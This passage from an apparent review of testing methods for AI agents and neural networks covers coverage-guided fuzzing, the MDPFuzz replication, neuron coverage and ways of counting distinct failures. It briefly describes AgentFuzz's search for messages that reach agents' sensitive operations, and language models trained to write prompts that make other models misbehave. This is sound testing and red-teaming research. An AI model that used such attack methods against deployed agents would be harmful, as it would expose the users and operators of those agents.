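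On 16 small applications, FLARE covered 96.9% of the valid orders, compared with 87.4% for the best of three rival tools. It covered about 91% of individual agents' behaviour, while LLM-Fuzzer, which mutates the user's requests, covered 90%. Excluding the three kinds of misbehaviour, both tools covered 100%, so the list of expected tasks was too coarse to distinguish them.

FLARE found 61 failures, and the rival tools found between two and six each. But 56 of FLARE's failures were not crashes, and the rival tools could detect only crashes. FLARE's oracle compares the log with a specification, so it can detect errors such as an agent analysing property listings in Milan when its instructions specified Rome. FLARE found five crashes, and LLM-Fuzzer found six.

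The advantage in failures may therefore come mostly from the oracle, as another experiment also suggests. When Hui and colleagues ran FLARE with Gemini 3 Pro instead of GPT-4.1, coverage fell from 96.9% to 90.6% for the orders and from 91.4% to 81.6% for individual behaviour, but the number of failures other than crashes rose from 56 to 67. The researchers attribute this rise to Gemini's better understanding of the logs. The coverage figures are only roughly comparable, because the model also helps write the checklist and decides what each run covered.

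Applying FLARE's oracle to the rival tools' logs, or running FLARE with the same oracle but without coverage guidance, would answer the question more directly. The published experiments include neither comparison.

### Distance to a sensitive operation

Instead of rewarding new behaviour, a search can reward runs that come close to a chosen place in the code. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Make Agent Defeat Agent*, did this with AgentFuzz, which looks for security holes that let a user's message reach a sensitive operation, such as running code or querying a database, without adequate checks. AgentFuzz first finds these operations in the agent's code and the chains of functions that lead to them. It then searches for a message that reaches each one, and chooses which seed to mutate using the score

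F = 0.5 × S + 0.5 / x − P

Here x is the smallest number of steps in the code between anything the run reached and the sensitive operation. S is a similarity score from 0 to 10, which a language model sets by comparing the names of the functions that ran with the names of those that lead to the operation. P is a repetition penalty, equal to 0.2 for each time the search has selected the seed plus 0.1 for each time it has selected the seed's chain of functions.

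Suppose a run came within two steps of the operation and has a similarity score of 8. If the search has selected the seed three times and its chain five times, the score is 4 + 0.25 − 1.1 = 3.15.

The similarity score is necessary because the model chooses which tool to call, and many agents look up that tool by name while they are running. Static analysis therefore often cannot find the connection between the main loop and the tool. When it can't, AgentFuzz treats the distance as infinite and 0.5 / x becomes 0, but the names can still provide guidance. For example, if the target is inside a document search that checks permissions, a run that used an ordinary document search is probably closer than one that searched the web.

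AgentFuzz found 34 vulnerabilities in 20 open-source agents, and the researchers confirmed all 34. It found 27 without the similarity score and 26 when it chose seeds at random. Distance alone therefore seems to have added almost nothing over random choice, but this is a weak test of its value because of how seeds are scored. Without the similarity score, moving from two steps away to one raises a seed's score by 0.25, while selecting the seed once lowers it by 0.3. The penalty would often outweigh the gain from distance, so the search would tend to rotate among its seeds.

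Distance to a place in the code is most useful as a guide when reaching that place with the wrong data is itself the failure. Liu and colleagues could confirm a vulnerability by checking whether a harmless piece of test data reached the sensitive operation. An airline agent's cancellation tool is also sensitive, but the agent calls it correctly for many customers. A run that cancels a protected ticket and a run that cancels an eligible one both reach the tool, so distance cannot guide the search from a correct cancellation to a wrongful one.

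## Checking whether coverage guidance finds more failures

A tool that records behaviour can find many failures because of its mutations or its oracle, even if the record adds nothing. To find out whether the record helps, a tester has to run the same search with and without it.

### A fair comparison

The versions with and without coverage guidance should share their oracle, mutations, starting seeds and budget. The version without guidance still needs a rule for keeping tests. If it keeps every test, as VeriGrey did without its feedback, its corpus grows much larger, and the size alone may cause a worse result. A stricter control keeps the same share of passing tests as the guided version but picks them at random.

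The budget can be a number of runs or an amount of time. Giving each method the same number of runs shows whether coverage leads the search to failures. If they get the same amount of time instead, the comparison also includes the time spent computing coverage, which is small beside a slow agent run but can be large beside a fast simulation.

The comparison should also include random testing. Suppose a search finds 60 failures with coverage guidance and 40 without it. Coverage guidance seems to help, but if random testing finds 80 equally varied failures, the tester should use random testing instead.

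Each version also needs several campaigns, because a lucky early failure can give a search much more to build on. Researchers often compare the results with the Mann–Whitney U test, which calculates how often chance alone would rank one group so far above the other. With three campaigns per version, there are 20 ways to divide the six results into two groups of three, and in 2 of them every result in one group beats every result in the other. Chance alone would therefore separate the groups completely 10% of the time, so three campaigns per version cannot reach the usual 5% threshold, even if every campaign with coverage beats every campaign without it. Five campaigns per version can reach it, because chance would separate the groups completely only 2 times in 252, or 0.8% of the time.

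Fuzzing researchers sometimes run many campaigns to compare two fuzzers. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing and other technologies* describes a comparison of AFLFast with AFL that used about 30 campaigns of 24 hours each. For an AI agent, 30 campaigns of 1,000 runs for each of two versions would take more than five days at the speed of Sorokin and colleagues' tests.

### MDPFuzz and familiar states

*MDPFuzz* (Pang, Yuan and Wang, 2021) describes a tool of the same name for testing agents that drive cars, steer aircraft or control simulated robots. Each agent is a neural network trained for one task, not a language model. MDP stands for Markov decision process, a task where the next state depends only on the current state and the agent's action. A test case is a starting state, such as the positions of 100 vehicles, and a failure is an event such as a collision or a fall.

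MDPFuzz picks a seed more often when a small random change to its starting state makes a large difference to the agent's total reward. The reward is the score used to train the agent. For example, a driving agent loses reward for running a red light. If a mutated test ends in a crash, MDPFuzz saves it as a finding. If the test passes, MDPFuzz keeps it as a seed when its reward was lower than its parent's or the run went through an unfamiliar sequence of states.

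To measure familiarity, it estimates the density of the sequence:

density = p(s₀) × [p(s₀, s₁) / p(s₀)] × [p(s₁, s₂) / p(s₁)] × …

Here p(s₀) measures how common the starting state is among earlier runs, and each fraction measures how common the next state is, given the current one. MDPFuzz estimates these values with two Gaussian mixtures, one for single states and one for pairs of consecutive states. A Gaussian mixture is a weighted sum of bell curves, which is highest where the search has seen many similar states. In one example, a new run has a density of 0.008, below the threshold of 0.01, so MDPFuzz keeps the test and updates the mixtures. The density of the same sequence then rises to 0.048, so similar runs no longer count as new.

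The mixtures save time when the corpus is large. Comparing a new run with 1,000 stored runs one by one took 54 seconds, while using the mixtures took a quarter of a second regardless of how many runs came before.

Pang and colleagues ran three 12-hour campaigns on each of five agents:

| Agent's task | Average tests | Average crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Driving (trained by reward) | 3,477 | 162 |
| Driving (trained by imitation) | 3,167 | 88 |
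| Avoiding other aircraft | 161,543 | 136 |
| Moving three robots to landmarks without collisions | 531,200 | 81 |
| Walking on two legs | 6,602 | 124 |

Pang and colleagues also ran MDPFuzz without the familiarity rule, so that it kept only passing tests with a lower reward, and reported fewer crashes. In the aircraft task, the two versions found similar numbers of crashes for the first four hours. The version without the rule then ran out of useful seeds, while the full version found 37 more crashes. They concluded that familiarity was a useful guide, but they did not compare either version with random testing on the same budget.

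### The replication

Mazouni, Gotlieb and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, checked this result twice, with the original code and with their own implementation. They found serious bugs in the original code. In the landmark task, the program stored a reference to each starting state instead of a copy. The state changed during the run, so the corpus filled with final states. In the walking task, about 20% of mutations changed nothing.

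The comparison was also in doubt. The published code contained a version without coverage for only one task, and that version still computed the densities without using them. Mazouni and colleagues suspect that the original experiments did the same for every task. If so, the version without coverage did all the computation for the densities but got no benefit from it.

After they fixed the code and removed this overhead, the version without coverage found more faults in three of the four original environments. In those three, it ran as many tests as the full version in less than half the time. It was also ahead from early in the campaigns, so speed was not the only reason for its lead. In the fourth environment, driving, the full version found more faults even though it ran fewer tests.

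The researchers then reimplemented the method from its published description and added three tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft and driving a taxi around a grid. Each method got 5,000 tests, so the time spent computing coverage no longer affected the number of faults found. They repeated each campaign five times, or three times for driving.

| Comparison over seven tasks | Result |
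|---|---|
| Without coverage against with coverage, aircraft | 175% more faults without |
| Without coverage against with coverage, driving | 33% more faults without |
| Without coverage against with coverage, other five tasks | At least as many faults without, and no large difference |
| Both searches against random testing | More faults than random testing in six tasks, about the same in one |

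Searching clearly helped, but the coverage signal did not. It also more than doubled the total running time in every task except driving.

The driving result reversed between the two experiments. Each experiment ran only three campaigns per version, so chance could explain the reversal. The two programs also computed familiarity differently. The original code used only a tenth of the states in each run to update its mixture for pairs, and it capped every fraction in the formula at 1. With that cap, a run can only look less familiar as it gets longer.

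The spacecraft task is the most relevant to rare failures. The agent failed from about 0.5% of starting states, so random testing would find about 25 failures in 5,000 tests. Neither search did noticeably better. Mazouni and colleagues tried four million evenly spaced starting states and found that the failures were concentrated in certain regions, which a search that learned from its failures should have been able to exploit. They attribute the result to a weakness in how both searches explore by mutation.

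Poor settings could also have made coverage look useless, so the researchers varied them. Changing the threshold from 0.01 to 0.1 or 1 made little difference, because most densities were close to either zero or infinity. The formula helps explain this, since it multiplies 99 fractions for a run of 100 states. If each fraction is 0.9, the product is about 0.00003, and if each is 1.1, it is about 12,500. Slight differences in familiarity therefore become enormous differences in density, and few runs fall near the threshold.

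The researchers also tried 20 combinations of the number of bell curves and how fast the mixtures adapt. Smaller values helped slightly in some tasks, but no combination was best overall or justified using the mixtures.

### Neuron coverage

*DeepXplore* (2017) proposed neuron coverage, the share of a neural network's neurons whose output exceeds a threshold on at least one test. Coverage depends heavily on the threshold. In an example with six neurons, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.75 lowers coverage from 67% to 17%.

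*DeepXplore* found that neuron coverage distinguished between sets of tests much better than code coverage did. A standard set of 10,000 images of handwritten digits activated only 57.7% to 83.6% of the neurons in three networks. More tests might activate more neurons, but this result does not show that the inactive neurons are related to mistakes.

Tools that aimed for high neuron coverage found many mistakes, but *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argued that they probably succeeded by searching for adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a network. Searching for such inputs might have worked just as well without measuring coverage.

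*Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) tested whether coverage guidance finds more failures by adding a coverage goal to two standard attacks. The attacks alter an image to make the network answer wrongly, and the added goal favors changes that activate more neurons. The attacks succeeded 65% of the time on average when the coverage goal had a weight of 0. The success rate fell to 53% with a weight of 1 and to 35% with a weight of 100,000. Part of this fall may be unrelated to coverage, since any second goal can interfere with the attack. An unrelated second goal would have been a useful control.

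The researchers also measured the correlation between coverage and attack success across 2,095 sets of tests. Combining eight networks, two attacks and four thresholds gave 64 correlations. Only two were strongly positive, both for the same network and attack, and 33 were negative.

High coverage also had side effects. In one experiment, the researchers started with 30 images of each digit and raised coverage by about 40%. The network then answered "8" for 45% of the images, because images of that digit already tended to activate the most neurons. Changing images so that the network answered "8" was an easy way to raise coverage, but it did not test a wider range of behaviour. When the researchers examined tests made by DeepXplore and a similar tool, they found driving scenes that had turned completely white but kept their original labels, even though nobody could work out the correct steering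 angle from such an image. Harel-Canada and colleagues warn against making neuron coverage the goal of test generation, though they do not say it is useless.

Later measures tried to avoid the arbitrary threshold. One of them, Neural Coverage, adds up how much neurons' outputs vary, separately and together. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) point out in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* that adding tests can lower it. If a neuron's outputs on two tests are 10 and −10, their variance is 100. Adding two tests with outputs of 5 and −5 reduces the variance to 62.5. The measure's designers ignore tests that lower the value, but the result then depends on the order of the tests.

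If a program's behaviour is repeatable, edge coverage has neither problem, because a covered edge stays covered. MDPFuzz's mixtures may have a related weakness because they adapt to new runs. An old kind of run could gradually come to count as new again, and the search would then reward it a second time.

### Coverage and bugs in ordinary software

Researchers also disagree about how well coverage predicts whether tests will find bugs in ordinary programs. Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, compared test suites by their coverage and by how many artificial faults they detected. The correlation was moderate to high overall, but low to moderate among suites of the same size. A larger suite tends to cover more code and detect more faults, so size can make coverage look more informative than it is. Chen, Gopinath and colleagues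 (2020) later questioned how the experiment controlled for size, and found a very strong correlation in their own experiments.

In *On the Reliability of Coverage-Based Fuzzer Benchmarking*, Böhme, Szekeres and Metzman (2022) ran 10 fuzzers on 24 programs with real bugs, using 20 campaigns of 23 hours for each combination. The fuzzers' code coverage correlated very strongly with the number of bugs they found. But coverage was less reliable for choosing between two fuzzers. Even where two fuzzers differed significantly in both coverage and bugs found, the one with higher coverage found fewer bugs on 10% to 15% of programs.

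Some of that disagreement may come from noise in the bug counts. *In Bugs We Trust?* (Madadi, Lee and colleagues, 2026) divided the programs from this experiment into random halves and ranked the fuzzers on each half. The bug rankings from the two halves agreed only weakly, while the coverage rankings agreed strongly. Coverage on one half even predicted the bug ranking on the other half better than bugs on the first half did. On a second collection of programs, chosen for comparing fuzzers by bugs, the two predictors did about equally well.

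A tester comparing two searches for agent failures has the same problem, because rare failures give noisy counts. But using coverage to compare the searches would be circular if one of them is designed to maximise it. Pang and colleagues reported that MDPFuzz explored more states with its familiarity rule than without it, but they measured this with the same mixtures that guided the search. The studies of ordinary fuzzers avoid this problem by checking coverage against bugs. However, the fuzzers they compare are all already guided by coverage, so the results do not show how much the guidance contributes.

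### Generators written by coding agents

In *Fuzzing with Agents?*, Vikram and Padhye (2026) directly measured the contribution of coverage guidance. They asked whether AI coding agents can write input generators good enough to make guidance unnecessary. An input generator is a program that makes random choices to build a structured input, such as valid JavaScript. A coverage-guided fuzzer can mutate the sequence of choices and keep the sequences that reach new code.

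Their system, Gentoo, gave a coding agent the source code of a Java library and up to an hour to write and improve a generator. One version of the agent could learn only from ordinary fuzzing statistics and the generated inputs. Two others also received reports on important branches that the inputs rarely took. The researchers tested seven libraries, repeated each experiment five times, and ran every generator for three hours with coverage guidance and three hours without it.

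| Who wrote the generator | Average gain in branch coverage from guidance | Libraries with a significant gain |
|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 7 of 7 |
| Agent without branch reports | −0.1% | 0 of 7 |
| Agent with branches ranked by program analysis | 0.8% | 0 of 7 |
| Agent with branches it ranked itself | 2.0% | 0 of 7 |

The human-written generators' largest gain from coverage guidance, 229%, came on a compression library. The human-written generator for that library produced random bytes, so the fuzzer had to use coverage guidance to find the file format gradually. The agents read the source code and wrote generators that produced the required header and tables from the start. On four of the seven libraries, at least one version of the agent produced generators that covered significantly more code than the human-written one. Each agent-written generator cost between $7.54 and $12.84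 on average.

A good generator cannot explain why guidance had no significant effect on a library that reads Java bytecode. The agents' generators covered 54% less than the human-written one, and the library rejected many of their inputs early, so guidance had plenty of room to help. One possible reason it didn't help significantly is that changing an early choice can alter most of the input that follows, so the new input may not keep what made its parent useful.

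The experiment measured branch coverage, so it does not show whether guidance would have found more bugs. The agents also ran short fuzzing sessions while writing their generators, and could use the results to improve them. Guidance from earlier runs may therefore still have helped while the agents were writing the generators, rather than during the final search.

For an airline agent, the equivalent would be a language model that reads the policy and writes many conversations about partly flown trips. A search would then rely less on keeping partial progress to find such trips. But this would help only with the situations the model included.

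### When new behaviour leads to failure

The MDPFuzz replication is evidence against one way of measuring familiarity, and Mazouni and colleagues say more research is needed to apply their conclusion to coverage guidance in general. *Curiosity Driven Testing for Sequential Decision Making Process* (2024) still aimed to find new behaviour but replaced the mixtures with a curiosity score. Kim and colleagues accept that even Neural Coverage might help guide test generation. In some agent studies, removing the signal did lower the results. VeriGrey's success on hard tasks, for example, fell by half without tool-sequence feedback.

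Coverage guidance should help when tests that come closer to a failure also produce new behaviour that the search can detect. For example, the airline agent fails only when a trip is partly flown and the customer has already raised another matter. Random testing needs 10,000 tests on average to produce both conditions, but only about 100 to produce a partly flown trip. If the agent responds to that trip by transferring the customer to a human, which it hadn't done in any earlier test, a coverage-guided search keeps the test. Each mutation of it then has a 1 in 100 chance of adding the other matter.

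How many tests this saves depends on how many other seeds the search keeps. If the corpus has 20 seeds with equal energy and only this one can lead to the failure, the search needs about 20 × 100 = 2,000 more tests. With 200 seeds it needs about 20,000, which is more than random testing needs. A signal that marks many irrelevant tests as new can therefore make the search slower than random testing, even if it also marks the right one.

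This may be what happened with MDPFuzz. A slightly different arrangement of 100 vehicles can produce an unfamiliar sequence of positions without bringing the car closer to a crash. The version without coverage kept only tests with a lower reward, which often means the agent is closer to failing. In the version with coverage, tests kept only for being unfamiliar would have left fewer runs for tests with a lower reward.

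Before running a full comparison, a tester can check for this problem by mutating 200 passing tests that the search kept because they showed new behaviour and 200 other passing tests chosen at random. If 10 mutations fail in the first group and 2 in the second, the signal is probably selecting useful seeds. Similar counts would be a warning, but they wouldn't prove that the signal is useless, because a failure may take several mutations to reach.

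## Counting distinct failures

A hundred failing tests may expose only one fault. For example, a search may keep rewording the same plea that gets an airline agent to wrongly change a basic economy ticket. Fixing that fault removes all hundred failures, so testers need to count distinct faults as well as failing tests.

### Crashes that share a bug

Fuzzing has the same problem, because one bug can crash a program on thousands of inputs. Many fuzzers group crashes by stack hash. The stack is the list of functions that had started but not finished when the program crashed. The fuzzer takes the most recent few, often three to five, and turns their names into a short code, the hash. It counts all crashes with the same hash as one failure.

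*Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (Klees et al., 2018) gives an example of how hashing the last few functions on the call stack can miscount bugs. Two functions, `f` and `g`, both call `format`, which corrupts a piece of text and passes it to `prepare`. That function passes the text to `output`, where the program crashes. A hash of the last three functions is the same whether `f` or `g` called `format`, so the tool correctly counts one bug. A hash of the last five also includes `f` or `g`, so the tool counts two. A hash of only the last two would match crashes from any other faulty function that passes bad text to `prepare`, so the tool would count different bugs as one.

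AFL distinguishes crashes by their coverage. It counts a crash as unique if the run took an edge that no earlier crash took, or missed an edge that every earlier crash took. If the program can reach one bug by two routes, AFL may count it twice.

To compare these counts with actual bugs, Klees and colleagues collected 57,142 inputs that crashed an old version of cxxfilt, a tool that makes the encoded names in compiled C++ programs readable. Developers had since fixed most of the bugs. Klees and colleagues built 812 versions of the program, one for each relevant change to its source code, and ran every input on every version. When an input stopped crashing the program after a change, they attributed the input to the bug that the change fixed.

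| What they counted | Number | Compared with actual bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs, identified by their fixes | 9 | |
| Stack hashes | 595 | 66 times too many |
| Crashes that AFL called unique | 57,044 | More than 6,300 times too many |

AFL's total is so high partly because it combines the counts from separate runs, and AFL compares crashes only within a run. Three of the nine bugs caused 98% of the crashes, while the rarest caused two crashes.

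About 16% of stack hashes also matched more than one bug. Both hashes for the rarest bug matched other bugs too, so a tester who kept one input per hash could easily have discarded every input that triggered it. Counting crashes also distorted the comparison between fuzzers. AFLFast found significantly more "unique" crashes than AFL, but only slightly more bugs per run, and that difference was not statistically significant.

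People who sort crashes by hand can also miss bugs. *FirmReBugger* (2026) describes a bug in a device's software that earlier testers had missed, probably because another bug had caused about 1,600 crashes that hid it.

### Similar wording

A wrongful cancellation leaves no crash stack, so testers of agents often compare failures by their text. They can use a model to convert each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. They can then link every pair of failures whose similarity exceeds a threshold and count each linked set as one failure mode.

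Suppose a search finds these ten failures, which come from three faults:

| Failures | What the agent did wrong | How the customer asked |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Changed a basic economy flight | Pleaded about a family emergency |
| 5–6 | Changed a basic economy flight | Threatened to complain |
| 7 | Moved one flight to another cabin | Pleaded about a family emergency |
| 8 | Moved one flight to another cabin | Asked briefly and politely |
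| 9–10 | Cancelled a partly flown trip | Asked for a refund |

Failures in the same row have a similarity of 0.90. Failure 7 has a similarity of 0.80 to failures 1–4, because the customers tell the same story, and 0.75 to failure 8. Failures 1–4 have a similarity of 0.70 to failures 5–6. All other pairs are below 0.5.

At a threshold of 0.85, each row becomes its own group, so the tester counts five failure modes and splits two of the faults. At 0.65, failures 1–8 form one group, and the tester counts two failure modes. The texts of failures 5 and 8 have little in common, but a chain of similar pairs puts them in the same group.

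A threshold of 0.72 gives three groups, which is the right number. But the groups are wrong, because failures 7 and 8 join failures 1–4 while failures 5 and 6 stand alone. No threshold sorts these ten failures correctly.

### Clusters of inputs and responses

The tester can also include what the agent did. Usually a language model describes what went wrong in each run, and a clustering program groups the descriptions. This makes it easier to separate failure 7 from failures 1–4, but the groups depend on how the model describes the failures. If the model writes "did not follow the policy" for both an unauthorised refund and a wrongful cancellation, the program will merge them. The program may also split one fault into several groups if the model focuses on details of the task, such as the file format the customer wanted.

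Even after clustering, vague names can hide differences between failures. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) barred the model that named its clusters from using words such as "verification" and "communicate", which could describe several different mechanisms. People may also need to correct the clusters. For example, a BMW expert helped Sorokin and colleagues merge theirs into six types of failure.

*ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tried to prevent the chains that put failures 5 and 8 together. It compared failures by their suspected cause, the situation that triggered them and the action that would have been correct. It also required the average similarity within each group to exceed, by a set margin, the highest similarity between any member and any failure outside the group. This produced 505 groups from 961 failures. Without the margin requirement there were only 23 groups, one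 of which contained 650 failures.

The margin affects the count. On a larger set of 1,244 failures, a margin of 0.02 gave 565 groups and a margin of 0.05 gave 659. The researchers chose 0.02 because it gave more groups shared by different agents, with similar accuracy. Even at 0.02, 361 of the 565 groups contained a single failure.

### Sorting by hand

A taxonomy is a fixed list of failure types, which people usually write after reading many failed runs. MAST, a taxonomy for multi-agent systems, has 14 types based on more than 1,600 runs, according to *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*. *BankerToolBench* (2026) divides the work between people and language models. A model describes the earliest clear mistake in each failed run, people help turn the descriptions into categories with rules for what belongs in each, and a model then sorts the mistakes into those categories.

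Broad categories combine different faults. The ProbeAgent paper sorts the 961 failures into eight fixed categories, and one of them, "incomplete", contains 264 failures from 163 of ProbeAgent's groups. In some of these failures, the agent planned an action but didn't carry it out. In others, it did the work but didn't save the result. ProbeAgent may split failures too finely, but these two faults probably need different fixes.

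Taxonomies can also split a fault across types when its failures fit more than one. An agent that forgets a flight was already flown and then cancels the trip has both lost information and broken a rule. In *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026), three people chose the main type of each of 536 failures from a list of four. Their agreement was only moderately good (a kappa of 0.62), even though they had practised on examples first.

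### Grouping by repair

The equivalent of Klees and colleagues' method for agents is to group failures that the same correction removes. A tester could add a reminder about basic economy tickets to the agent's instructions and rerun all ten failed tests. If failures 1–6 disappear and the others remain, those six probably share a fault.

Grouping failures by repair can merge distinct faults when the correction is broad. An instruction to check every rule before calling a tool, for example, might remove all three faults at once. Grouping by repair can also split a fault, because some failures have several possible corrections. *Localizing Emergent Failures in Agentic AI* (Li, Song et al., 2026) distinguishes failures that any one of several corrections can remove from those that need two corrections together. If the tester stops at the first correction that works, two failures with the same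 cause can end up in different groups. CanTest avoids some of this ambiguity by always attributing the failure to the earliest error whose correction would have made the run succeed.

Chance is a bigger problem for agents than for cxxfilt. When Luan and colleagues reran each of their 536 failures three times without changing anything, the same failure came back in 68% of reruns, and only 41% of the failures came back all three times. A useless correction would therefore appear to remove the original failure about a third of the time. Most of the reruns without the original failure must have failed in a different way, since starting again rarely led to success.

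The tester therefore needs to compare each correction with plain reruns. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026), 16% of failed runs succeeded when the agent tried again from an earlier point, and the researchers credited a repair only with successes beyond that. Luan and colleagues also kept the earlier part of the run the same by replaying the recorded replies of the model and its tools up to the point of correction. Their best method repaired only 20% of the failures, so a tester could not have grouped the other 80% this way.

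### How ProbeLLM looks for failure modes

ProbeLLM aims to find many failure modes, with several examples of each. Huang and colleagues tested it on models that answer single questions, not on agents. They suggest measuring the value of a search by

U = Σ min(nₖ, m)

where nₖ is the number of failures found in mode k and m is a cap. The cap stops a search from raising its score indefinitely with one mode, but still rewards a few extra examples, which help to confirm that the mode is real. With m = 5:

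| What the search found | Score |
|---|---|
| 100 failures in one mode | 5 |
| 5 failures in each of four modes | 20 |
| 1 failure in each of 20 modes | 20 |

The score's accuracy depends on the grouping. If a clustering program wrongly splits the 100 failures in the first row into 20 groups of five, the score rises from 5 to 100.

ProbeLLM does not maximise this score directly, because it sorts failures into modes only after the search ends. Instead, it builds two trees of questions, in which each new question branches from an earlier one. The "Macro" tree explores new topics, and the "Micro" tree makes small changes to existing questions. The search chooses a tree and then works its way down, each time picking the branch with the highest value of

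E/N + β √(ln P / N)

Here N is the number of questions the search has tried through that branch, E is the number of those the model got wrong, and P is the number tried through the branch's parent. The constant β controls how strongly the search favours branches it has rarely tried.

If β is 0.5 and P is 100, a branch with 24 failures in 40 tries scores 0.60 + 0.17 = 0.77. A branch with one failure in four tries scores 0.25 + 0.54 = 0.79, so the search picks it despite its lower failure rate.

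When the search reaches a question with room for another branch, a language model writes a new question. In the Macro tree, it is given a representative question from each cluster of existing questions and has to choose a different topic. In the Micro tree, it might replace a name or another detail. It can run Python code or search the web to work out the correct answer, and a judge compares the tested model's answer with the correct one.

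After the search, a language model describes how each wrong answer differs from the correct one. ProbeLLM embeds the question and this description together, then clusters the embeddings with HDBSCAN, which finds dense groups and labels isolated failures as noise. To describe a large cluster, a language model reads typical failures from its centre and unusual ones from its edge. ProbeLLM pairs each edge failure with the most similar question that the tested model got right, which helps show where the failure mode ends.

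### What ProbeLLM found

Huang and colleagues tested 12 models, with 100 generated questions for each of five benchmarks. The models got between 31% and 90% of the questions wrong, depending on the model and benchmark. For four of the models, the researchers also clustered failures from the original benchmarks. The table gives the number of clusters, with the approximate number of failures they contained in brackets:

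| Model | Original benchmarks | ProbeLLM |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2 (228) | 11 (149) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4 (121) | 10 (108) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 (241) | 19 (239) |
| Ministral 14B | 6 (150) | 18 (191) |

For Llama, the total numbers of failures were almost equal, but ProbeLLM's failures formed nearly five times as many clusters, so finding more failures does not fully explain its larger number of clusters. Some clusters may be variations on a topic rather than separate faults, because the Micro tree generates several versions of the same question, and these tend to form small, dense clusters. One of the clusters for GPT-5.2 concerns "Hyperfine Splitting in EPR Spectroscopy", which describes the topic of the questions rather than the model's error.

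Fewer clusters do not always mean fewer faults either. GPT-3.5 Turbo had an error rate of 75% and 16 clusters, while GPT-5.2 had an error rate of 29% and 5 clusters. A cluster needs several failures, so a model that fails less often tends to have fewer clusters even if its failures are just as varied.

HDBSCAN also labelled as noise between 32% and 51% of the failures that ProbeLLM found in the five models with reported figures. This share was lower than the 61% and 77% for two earlier methods on Llama, but it is a serious drawback for anyone looking for rare failures, because a fault that appears only once will usually count as noise.

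To check the clusters, the researchers varied the clustering program's settings. Pairs of failures that were grouped together under at least one setting were grouped together under 55% to 82% of settings on average, depending on the model. The researchers also showed people four failures from one cluster and one from another, and people picked out the odd one 93% of the time, compared with 20% by guessing. This result is good evidence that most clusters were coherent, but weaker evidence that each cluster was a separate fault, because people could have recognised the odd one by its topic.

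### What to report

A useful report gives the number of distinct failure modes, the number of runs it took to find them and the number of cases of each. For example, an invented search of 1,000 runs might produce 400 failing tests:

| Failure mode | Failing tests | Reruns that failed in the same way |
|---|---|---|
| Changes a basic economy ticket | 388 | 82% |
| Moves one flight to another cabin | 9 | 40% |
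| Cancels a partly flown trip | 3 | 10% |

The last column shows which faults a developer should be able to reproduce easily. *FuzzingBrain-Bench V1* (2026) counts a crash only if three runs all produce the same signature. This rule would be too strict for agents, because a fault that appears in one out of five runs would pass less than 1% of the time.

Rerunning the same test cannot show whether a fault also affects other tasks. ProbeAgent therefore uses new tasks that keep the suspected cause of a failure but change details such as the subject or file format. It tested 94 suspected causes on at least three new tasks each. The error never came back for 48 of them, and it came back in at least two-thirds of the tasks for only 20.

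A test report should explain how the tester grouped the failures and how much the count changes with a different grouping threshold. People can check the grouping by judging whether pairs of failures have the same fault, without knowing which group each failure came from. Pairs from the same group can reveal different faults that the method merged, and similar pairs from different groups can reveal a single fault that it split.

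The ProbeAgent paper reports a similar check on 30 failures. Two people accepted the description of each failure's own group 90% of the time and rejected the description of a similar group 83% of the time. In some of the cases where they did not reject the similar group's description, ProbeAgent may have counted the same fault twice.

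## Keeping the search from repeating known failures

A search that selects seeds by their past failures spends most of its time on the failures it has already found most often. In the airline example with four failure modes, 100 random runs typically give ten cases of A (changing a basic economy ticket) and one of B (moving one flight to another cabin). A search that picks seeds in proportion to their failures would then pick an A seed 10 times out of 11.

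Suppose 40% of mutations fail in the same way as their parent and the rest pass. The next 100 runs give about 36 more cases of A (91 × 0.4) and 4 more of B (9 × 0.4). Another 100 random runs would give only about 11 failures, but none of the 40 found by mutation belongs to a new mode.

Running the search for longer doesn't correct the imbalance, because new failures join the corpus in the same ratio of ten to one. After 1,000 runs, the search has about 337 cases of A, 34 of B and none of C or D. Random testing would have had a 59% chance of finding C in the last 900 runs. There is also a 37% chance that the first 100 runs contain no case of B, in which case the search would usually mutate only A seeds until its budget ran out.

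### Limits and fresh tests

The simplest remedy is to limit how much effort each mode receives. The search could choose a mode first, with equal probability, and then a seed within that mode. The next 100 runs would then produce about 20 cases of A and 20 of B. CanTest's weighting is a softer version of this rule. With a limit, the search must sort failures into modes as it runs, and the limit doesn't help it find C or D.

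Random tests can find failures such as C. If the search reserves 20% of its last 900 runs for random tests, it makes 280 random runs in total, which gives it a 24% chance of finding C. It then misses about 50 of the 371 failures it would otherwise have reported, but nearly all of those 50 are repeats.

Fresh tests work best when combined with a limit. Suppose a random test finds C when the search already has 200 failures. The search would pick the new seed in about one of every 200 guided runs if it selected seeds in proportion to failures, but in a third of the runs if A, B and C had equal shares.

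### Rewarding distance from earlier tests

A search can also discourage repetition without sorting failures into modes. It archives earlier tests or failures and gives a new test extra reward for differing from them, usually measuring the difference by comparing text embeddings.

Much of the work on such rewards concerns attack generators, language models that researchers train with reinforcement learning to write prompts that make another model misbehave. Reinforcement learning makes rewarded outputs more likely. This can cause worse repetition than seed selection does, because each success changes the generator. Perez and colleagues trained the generator that ended up using the word "invisible" in 78% of its questions, even though they penalized it for moving too far from the original model. Weakening the penalty drew more offensive replies but reduced variety.

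Their experiments also used failures more gently. They put five of the original half-million questions into the generator's prompt as examples, strongly favouring questions that had drawn offensive replies. A question whose reply scored 90% for offensiveness was about 3,000 times as likely to be chosen as one whose reply scored 10%. This method drew offensive replies more often than unguided generation, and its questions were about as varied. One likely reason they stayed varied is that new questions never joined the pool of examples, so the preference for past failures could not build on itself.

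With reinforcement learning, the collapse can be extreme. When *Explore, Establish, Exploit* (2023) removed a reward for variety, its generator wrote prompts that just repeated the words "would you".

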